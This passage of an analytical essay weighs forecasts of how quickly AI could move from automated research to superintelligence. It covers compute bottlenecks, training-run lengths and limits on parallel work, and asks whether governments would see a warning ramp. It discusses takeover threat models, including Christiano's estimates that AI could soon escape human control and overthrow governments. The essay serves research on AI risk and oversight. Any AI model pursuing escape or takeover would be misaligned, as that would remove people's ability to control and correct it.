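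In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecasters replied that their forecast does rely substantially on intuitive judgement, and that any such forecast must, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also see milestones as a complement to growth equations, which can miss when AI becomes able to do something it couldn't do before. This is a fair defence of attempting a forecast, but it gives no reason to trust a median of one year over a median of three.

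Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professionals at the forecasting company FutureSearch, who forecast slower progress. The FutureSearch group estimated that people would need 11.5 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, but it expected the step to take a full calendar year. These two medians suggest an average speed-up of about 12 times, compared with more than 60 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

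### Revisions from December 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has since replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses one model to forecast both when the milestones arrive and the time between them. It predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the earlier work had, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point.

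The first milestone also changed, from a superhuman coder to an "Automated Coder". A company at the frontier has an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is easier to picture than the original milestone's workforce, 30 times as large and 30 times as fast, but it is a different event. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch (2026) reports a similar swing for the superhuman coder. The *AI 2027* forecasters drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026.

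By August 2026, the group could replace some of its guesswork with a trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract 1, so that no help counts as zero, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when an Automated Coder arrived. The remainder would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

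The starting value for uplift is uncertain, even though it describes the present. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months.

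The August model also began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which made a very rapid rise in capability less likely. Kokotajlo's overall median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They judged that AI was advancing 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

Less than three months later they changed their minds, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Each also puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work,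 which they call "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", will arrive before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

The November update relies on several extrapolations. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line and gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Another projects the labour uplift that companies report and gives mid-2028. A third uses Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI does and gives late 2027. None of the three allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work.

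The project's full model does allow for it. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May. The February date deserves little weight. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance, and the model had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

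The update gives more information about when the climb would start than about how long it would take, but its probabilities also limit the duration. An AI that can automate all white-collar work can also do AI research. So even if a superhuman researcher were certain to arrive by the end of 2027, a 35% chance of the white-collar system by then would mean that both arrive within fourteen months in at least a third of cases.

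In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes that AI is improving this fast. He compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, while the November revision depends mostly on Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

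### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Paul Christiano co-invented the training method behind ChatGPT and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies would have AI systems that are much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel summarises Christiano's estimate as a one-in-three chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government.

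In one of his Hinton Lectures that month, he described a high risk of an actual takeover within three years and a "material risk" of one within six to eighteen months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). These estimates are compatible with the one-year forecast, since AI systems might be able to take over without doing so.

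Christiano argues from a recent case instead of dividing the future into steps. In his view, AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and he asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but it also attracts more attention and money. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his expectation as much faster gains within the next year or two. The comparison shows that progress in a research field can speed up suddenly, but it is weaker evidence about duration, because a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for an experiment to run.

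He also doubts that anyone would react in time. He told Patel that companies' risk assessments and public governance are probably too immature to detect when development starts to go wrong. That would lengthen the detection lag just as the time available to react shrinks.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who work on AI risks still think the extreme ones are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

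### Hours, days and weeks: the older claims

Earlier forecasts were much shorter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, defended a rise over weeks or hours in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as a book in 2013. His fullest argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), relied mainly on human evolution. Natural selection turned ape brains into human ones in a few million years, with no sign that each further gain in intelligence needed vastly more selection than the one before. He argued that an AI improving its own design could therefore keep finding gains, each of which would help it find the next. This argument supports high returns to research, but it includes no estimate of how long one round of improvement takes, so it doesn't show that the rise would take only hours or weeks.

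In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by speed. A fast transition would take minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a slow one unlikely. In his account, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard the system is to improve. The effort would rise sharply once the AI did most of the work on itself. The system might be easy to improve if computers were already plentiful and only one insight was missing, or if the AI could quickly read everything people had written. He warned that in a fast transition people would have hardly any time to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on preparations already in place.

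Neither argument accounts for the months developers now spend training a leading model. A company that must retrain a model to benefit from a discovery cannot complete many rounds of retraining in a week, so the old figures could hold only if most of the gains came from improving finished models.

### Why the figures cannot be lined up

| Author | Date | Start event | End event | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
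| Yudkowsky | 2008, in book form 2013 | AI becomes able to improve itself | AI far more intelligent than anything else | Hours to weeks |
| Bostrom | 2014 | AI matches an individual human in general ability | AI far beyond all of humanity combined | Minutes to days if fast, months or years if moderate |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | About 1 year (80% range: 3 months to over 70 years) |
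| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | About 4 months |
| FutureSearch, in Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | About 1 year |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably under 14 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of the forecast | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance of under 14 months |
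| Christiano, in thezvi | November 2026 | Date of the forecast | AI much better than people at almost everything and beyond their control | "Reasonable chance" of under 1 year |

The durations in the last column have different starting points. Those from 2025 and earlier start when AI reaches some level of ability. Those from November 2026 start on the day of the forecast, so they also include the wait for AI to reach that level. Progress during Christiano's year could be slow for eleven months and very fast for one, or it could accelerate steadily throughout, and a government's chances of reacting in time would be very different in the two cases.

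Even within a single forecast, the time depends on which milestones are chosen. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates, superintelligence comes thirteen months after the superhuman coder but nine months after the superhuman researcher. A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. The 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher required it to be 30 times as fast as the best human and available in 30 times the numbers. Lifland and colleagues now describe the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers without any people over the world's best researchers without any AI.

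Davidson and Houlden's figure of three years of progress in a few months cannot be added directly to the table, because it describes an amount of progress rather than the time between two milestones. Converting it would require an estimate of how many years of progress separate a superhuman researcher from superintelligence.

The forecasts also assume different conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed, while the later forecasts assume that companies move as fast as they technically can, or at least that nobody deliberately slows them down.

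The end event matters most for estimating how long a halt would remain possible, and nearly all of these forecasts define that event by what AI can do. Christiano's end event comes closest to marking when a halt would no longer be possible, because it includes the loss of control.

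## Whether scarce compute and long training runs would slow it

Most of the forecasts above assume that a huge AI workforce could keep doing useful research on a fixed number of chips. Critics doubt this because researchers find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, which takes compute and time. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that used to serve two thousand people, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

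Compute and time are separate constraints. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but a three-month training run would still delay everyone who needs the finished model.

### The highest speed that fixed compute allows

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, states the compute objection with a formula that economists use for factories. Applied to AI research, the formula gives the pace of software progress, Y, as

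Y = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour. Both equal 1 today, so Y does too. The weight of compute, w, is one half in Davidson's examples. The parameter ρ sets how well labour and compute replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1, as in Davidson and Houlden's growth equations. Below 0, labour and compute are complements, so increasing one has limited effect without more of the other.

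Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so Y approaches w^(1/ρ) and never exceeds it. With w = 1/2 and ρ = −0.5, that limit is (1/2)^(−2), or 4, so software improves at most four times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company adds.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Maximum pace |
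|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | None |

The four cases are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but they differ sixfold with 900 times the labour, the increase that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation.

Davidson quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection. Epoch found no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, close to the first row of the table. Epoch concluded that at this value a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden, who expect several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also doubt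 the loop would last beyond one.

Davidson could not tell how Epoch had arrived at its figure, but the growth equations give something close to it. If the company had unlimited researchers, software would start out improving at the maximum of 5.7 times today's pace. More labour could not raise that pace, and ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each doubling of software would cut the pace by 16% on Davidson and Houlden's central values. After ten doublings, which would take 13 months, software would be improving no faster than it does today. Ten doublings of software in their sense equal about five doublings of training efficiency, a gain of roughly thirtyfold, or one and a half orders of magnitude.

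The formula is also very sensitive to the weight w. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 32 if compute and labour are weighted equally, 6 if compute has a weight of 0.7, and more than 400 if it has a weight of 0.3. Equal weighting is defensible, because AI companies compete hard for both chips and researchers, but nobody has measured the weight precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

### Why figures from factories may mislead

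Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates of ρ from the wider economy, which he puts between −1.2 and −0.15. The estimates are hard to make and often contradict one another. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, which should help more in research than on a production line.

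Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but in time invent methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Factories may need decades for this, but Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. He also credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with an extreme case in which infinitely many AI researchers work through an experiment's calculations in their heads, using no experimental compute. This is impossible in practice, but it shows that the fixed maximum cannot hold for an unlimited number of researchers.

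These points weaken the evidence for a low maximum but don't show that the maximum is high. Davidson's more substantial reply is that research needs experiments, not compute as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both inputs to research, whereas the objection assumes that one of them is fixed.

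A critic can answer that only large experiments count, because researchers learn little from small models. The limit would then be how many experiments they can run at, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the biggest training runs have grown much faster than the stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This reply is fair for the world as a whole but weaker for the leading companies, which may have kept up their own large experiments by taking a growing share of the chips.

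Some evidence supports the critic. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that his team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests of its own. The advances that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. A company with fixed compute could still discover such methods, but it would not have enough compute to test many candidates.

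Davidson also estimates ρ by working backwards from the maximum speed of software progress. He thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold, because they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system. A maximum that high would rule out most of the economic estimates and leave ρ between −0.2 and 0. But the argument rests on his intuition about the maximum, which is what the critics dispute. Davidson allows that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

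His last reply is that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments. It might extrapolate from small models, build better tools around finished models, or have AI systems generate their own training data. In the factory formula, the weakest input limits output, but a company that can choose between routes is limited only by its best one.

He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion early but could well block it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. Such a rise would fit five years of progress into one. Davidson and Houlden give a 57% chance of fitting three years into one and an 18% chance for ten, which implies a chance between those figures for five. His range overlaps with theirs but extends lower.

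### A history of lopsided growth

Greenblatt also argues against the formula from the history of the field. Since 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the labour of researchers at the frontier has grown by three or four. If labour and compute were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit by now.

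The factory figure, a ρ of −0.4, is hard to reconcile with the way companies have kept paying for both more researchers and more compute. Suppose that compute has outgrown labour by 4.5 orders of magnitude since 2012. If the two were in balance in 2012, 10% more compute today would speed up research by less than 0.2%, and companies would be foolish to buy it. If labour and compute are in balance today instead, extra researchers would have made almost no difference in 2012.

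Davidson and Houlden mention a related thought experiment that Greenblatt has explored with Eli Lifland. In it, the leading companies have one thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one thirtieth of the speed. If AI would improve far more slowly under those conditions, it would be a strange coincidence if having more researchers who think faster stopped helping just above the present level.

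This coincidence is less strange than it sounds, because companies adjust their hiring and chip purchases to each other, which should keep them near the point where both are scarce. Price changes also complicate the historical argument. Computing has become far cheaper while researchers have become more expensive, so companies would have shifted towards compute at almost any elasticity.

The historical argument does not answer a version of the objection that counts large experiments. Training runs grew along with compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run did not rise by eight orders of magnitude and may hardly have changed. If so, labour and near-frontier experiments stayed roughly in proportion, and there is no historical evidence of what happens when they don't.

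### Four companies and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies instead of using estimates from manufacturing. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method uses price changes to estimate how well compute and researchers replace each other. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that wants to keep research costs down will use more compute per researcher, and a larger shift means easier replacement. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to researchers, the company would use a hundred times as much compute per researcher at an elasticity of 2, ten times as much at 1, and the same amount at 0.

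Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute of 2.58 when they use raw compute as the input. At that value, labour would replace compute so well that limited compute would not cap the speed of progress. The estimate falls to −0.10 when they use near-frontier experiments as the input. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

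The same spending data support both answers because the prices of the two inputs, compute and near-frontier experiments, moved in opposite directions relative to salaries. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply compared with salaries, and companies spent a larger share of their money on compute, as they would if it could replace people. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies spent a larger share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, probably because they could not do without them.

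To see what depends on the answer, take β from the growth equations, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ, which reflects the penalty for parallel work. Whitfill and Wu work out when software would grow explosively with compute fixed:

- If the elasticity is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is easily true on Davidson and Houlden's central values of 0.6 and 0.25.
- If it is exactly 1, the returns to research (r) must exceed 1.
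- If it is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

These conditions concern growth that accelerates without end. An elasticity below 1 could still allow a large temporary burst, as the table of maximum speeds shows.

The estimates are too fragile to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. One of the two inputs to their second estimate is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. Using the same ratio throughout makes that input constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could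 be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the salaries come partly from job advertisements. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. They nonetheless describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimate stayed around or below zero in every check.

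They do give a reason to doubt the more optimistic estimate. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This supports the critics, though only slightly, given the quality of the data.

Two kinds of evidence would help show whether scarce compute would slow an intelligence explosion. AI companies could disclose how they have divided their compute between research and training each year. Researchers could also run trials that give some teams more compute and others more help from AI, and compare how much each team achieves. Whitfill and Wu plan such trials, and Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve on shaky data. A useful trial would test whether AI systems can predict from small experiments what will work at full size. If results carry over from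 models a thousandth the size of frontier models, a company can run a thousand times as many informative experiments. If AI systems keep getting better at such predictions, scarce compute will limit progress less and less.

### How the length of each round shapes the curve

Even with plentiful compute, each round of improvement would take time. Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion usually leave out this generation time. In growth equations, improvement is continuous, as if each small gain in software immediately sped up the search for the next. That is why the equations can produce a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve rises to infinity.

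Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, capability can reach infinity by some date only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit in before that date, and their gains must add up without limit. If the rounds last a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. If they last a month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, they total two months, and even small gains can be enough if they add up without limit.

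In the following example, the software becomes twice as good in every round, and the first round takes a month. The figures show how many times better the software is than at the start.

| Months since the start | Every round takes a month | Each round takes half as long as the last | Rounds halve, but never take less than a quarter of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
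| 2 | 4 | Infinite | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | – | 256 |
| 12 | 4,096 | – | 18 trillion |

A minimum round of about a week removes the asymptote, but growth is still extremely fast. If eight doublings count as one year of progress, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the last column shows five and a half years of progress after twelve months, compared with one and a half years for monthly rounds.

Monthly rounds could also be dangerous if each brought a larger gain than the last. If the first round made the software twice as good, the next multiplied that by four, the next by eight, and so on, the software would be two million times better after six months, the equivalent of more than two and a half years of progress. Growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite.

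Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. An AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better main training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machinery takes decades. He describes a plausible explosion in which growth accelerates while AI shortens the rounds from human to machine speeds, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off as the software approaches its limits.

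Ord's argument removes the most extreme results in the earlier models, such as the runs in which software doubles every twenty minutes, but it affects the moderate results much less. He warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, because each year would then bring a decade of progress.

He also argues that if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating, but outside observers could not infer that an asymptote lay ahead. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

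### Training runs of three months

If a leading model takes three months to train, a year has room for four rounds of full retraining. Three years of progress from software alone needs 24 doublings, so fitting it into one year would require each new model's software to be 64 times better than its predecessor's. If the same progress happened in four months, almost all of it would have to come from a single round.

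A company could avoid much of this delay by improving finished models instead of replacing them. It could also shorten the training runs. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's earlier paper on automating AI research, point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. If a company found a method that made training four times as efficient, it could cut a twelve-week run to six weeks and still train with twice the effective compute.

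Davidson and Houlden include this tradeoff in a variant of their model. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the company must halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software. In a typical case where progress accelerates, this raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from about five to six.

| Total AI progress | Time allowed | Without retraining | With retraining |
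|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | One year | 56% | 57% |
| Ten years or more | One year | 17% | 19% |
| Three years or more | Four months | 41% | 41% |
| Ten years or more | Four months | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, including retraining in the simulations makes fast progress slightly more likely. This may be partly chance, since the simulations draw their inputs at random and the main results differ by a percentage point between runs. But retraining also softens slowdowns, because when progress decelerates, the company can let training take longer and use the efficiency gains this frees up to make better models.

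The result suggests that a company in the middle of an explosion could spare the software progress needed to shorten its training runs. Cutting a run from three months to one week takes 3.7 halvings. If each halving uses one doubling of software, the cut uses about half a year of progress. It could use nearer a full year, because halving a run takes a doubling of training efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden elsewhere count as two doublings of software. But the result doesn't show that runs could become as short as the model requires, because the variant has no minimum length for a training run, and Ord thinks such a minimum is the most likely limit.

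### Limits on working in parallel

An AI workforce would consist largely of copies, and copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same things twice, but a laboratory that doubles all its inputs to do the same research twice only gets a second copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing.

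The growth equations include a penalty for parallel work, but each doubling of research input still raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, however large the effort has become. Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that there may instead be a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. The chance of an explosion would then also depend on how quickly better technology raises that limit, which the usual models leave out.

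On Davidson and Houlden's central values, if full automation takes research straight to the limit and the limit never moves, each doubling of software cuts the pace by 16%, because ideas get harder to find and extra researchers don't help. To keep the pace steady, each doubling would have to raise the limit by 19%. Better AI might do this, for example by dividing problems into more independent parts or by sharing results instantly among copies. No measurement shows whether each doubling would raise the limit by closer to 5% or 50%.

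Trammell's limit also weakens the usual evidence for an explosion. The evidence that r is above 1 comes from years when a few thousand people did the research, probably well below any such limit. Historical growth rates could therefore look favourable until the limit applied. Unlike a shortage of compute, the limit would remain if the company doubled its chips.

### Prevented, cut short or stretched

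The objections have different effects on how long an explosion would last. The table compares these effects by adding one constraint at a time to Davidson and Houlden's central values, leaving out their distant ceiling on software. Without that ceiling, r stays at 1.2. Software starts at eight times its old pace in every row except the first after the unconstrained case, where it starts at 5.7 times, the most that row's elasticity allows.

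| Constraint | Time to one year of progress | Time to three years of progress | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months | 6 months | – |
| ρ = −0.4, with unlimited researchers | 8 months | 15 years | Prevented |
| ρ = −0.2 | 4.5 months | 6 years | Cut short |
| ρ = −0.1 | 3.6 months | 27 months | Cut short |
| Parallel work at a fixed limit | 6 months | 10 years | Cut short |
| Parallel limit rises 19% with each doubling | 3 months | 9 months | Stretched |
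| New models only once a month | 4 months | 8 months | Stretched |
| New models only every three months | 6 months | 12 months | Stretched |

In the rows with new models at fixed intervals, the time runs until a finished model contains the improvements. This assumes that researchers keep finding better methods while they wait for that model.

The results for ρ between −0.2 and 0 support an explosion less strongly than Davidson concludes. He finds that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That finding concerns the pace of progress at a given amount of labour, and even there the table of maximum speeds shows a threefold gap at 900 times the labour. The effect on acceleration is larger. At ρ = −0.1 and 900 times the labour, 1% more labour adds 0.34% to the research input instead of 0.5%. In the median case, even this mild shortage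 of compute lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8, and because r is then below 1, progress slows from the first day.

But the result reverses if better software also makes useful experiments need less compute, so that every doubling of software doubles the number of these experiments as well as the workforce. Labour and experiments then grow at the same rate, and it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. With the same values for λ and β, three years of progress would take less than two months if new models were available immediately. Davidson and Houlden did not choose β for such a case, so the figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In practice, the time needed to train each model would probably become the tighter limit.

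The disagreement about compute is therefore mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that shrink as software improves. If they can, the explosion is fast, and its pace depends on how long training runs take. If they need experiments near frontier scale, it fades after a year or two of progress.

Slowing the whole explosion would give governments more time to stop the work, because every stage would come later. If the explosion instead ends early, the most advanced systems may be out of reach for years, but the first year's worth of progress arrives almost as quickly as it would otherwise. Across all the constraints in the table, that progress takes between three and eight months. If a serious harm needs only one more year's worth of AI progress after full automation, scarce compute would delay it by a few months at most.

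## Whether a detectable ramp would come first

A government that waits until AI research is fully automated may have only months left to react, so it may have to act earlier. It could do so if AI had already been speeding up research for some time and officials knew about it. But a company could work at twice its old pace for a year without any government noticing.

### How partial automation changes the pace

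AI systems are taking over research tasks a few at a time. Each task they take over leaves people more time for the rest, so research should speed up well before they take over the last one. Davidson and Houlden reason that if fully automated research made software progress 30 times as fast, earlier systems might already have made it ten times as fast.

Hard-to-automate tasks could hold the pace down until late, however. Suppose AI does every task it has mastered 30 times as fast as people do. If every result needs every task in fixed amounts, the tasks left to people limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law:

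pace = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/30)

where s is the share of tasks that AI has taken over, weighted by the time people used to spend on them. But researchers may be able to do more of whatever has become cheap, for example by running many quick tests instead of thinking hard about which test to run. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the pace is 30^s.

| Share of tasks automated | Pace if every result needs every task | Pace if tasks can partly replace one another |
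|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 15 |
| 95% | 12 | 25 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 |

If the automated share rises steadily from zero to 100% over four years and every result requires every task, research reaches twice its old pace 23 months before full automation and ten times its old pace only three months before. If tasks can partly replace one another instead, it reaches those milestones 38 and 15 months before. In this example, hard tasks shorten the warning but don't remove it.

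The share of tasks automated may not rise steadily. If the last 5% of tasks took as long to automate as all the others, the company would spend years at more than ten times its old pace. The ramp would be long, but it would be dangerous even before automation was complete.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last. Debugging is one candidate. They report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

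*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. This distinction matters for measuring a ramp. Models that merge the two imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats this as implausible.

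In the fixed-amounts column above, with half the tasks automated, making AI ten times more efficient raises the pace only from 1.9 to 2.0. Raising the automated share from 50% to 80% more than doubles the pace. If research works like that, a government learns little from counting a company's AI agents and much more from finding out which tasks still need people.

### What the models imply about its length

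Davidson and Houlden simulate a ramp in one variant of their growth model. AI at first adds 10% to the pace of software progress. The addition then grows linearly for five years to a final value drawn from the same range of 2 to 32 as before. With the median inputs, software progress reaches more than twice its old pace within the first year, which would give a government more than four years of warning.

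But Davidson and Houlden assumed the five years. They chose the figure because they expect compute for AI development could keep growing quickly for about that long, through 12 doublings, or a 4,096-fold increase. The variant therefore provides no evidence that a ramp would last five years instead of one.

A ramp is not necessarily reassuring, because a gradual start can still lead to very fast progress later. With the ramp included, the chance that software alone produces ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, and the chance that it does so in four months rises from 12% to 24%. Davidson and Houlden think this is because the version with the ramp uses more favourable inputs. It starts earlier, when easy gains are still available, so the median for the returns to research (r) is 1.7 instead of 1.2 and the ceiling is three years further away.

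*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) considers chip research alongside software. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. The paper gives conditions under which automated research labour and economic output would grow to infinity in finite time, but these conditions don't establish how long a ramp would last.

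Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the threshold more carefully by distinguishing feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, which is arguably true of most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration is stricter because it requires AI systems to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They find that present feedback is too weak to meet this standard but is getting stronger. They don't estimate when it will be strong enough, so their work doesn't show how long a ramp would last either.

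AI companies are still buying chips and hiring people, and higher revenue from better AI pays for more of both. An official who sees progress speeding up therefore cannot tell from the pace alone whether the acceleration would continue if spending stopped growing. A cap on new chips would slow the companies down if the acceleration depends on that spending, but would hardly affect them otherwise.

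### What Anthropic reports about its own research

The models don't predict how long a ramp would last, so the best available evidence is whether one has already begun. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is led by Claude, its AI system, meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues cite almost the same figures but date the rise from March.

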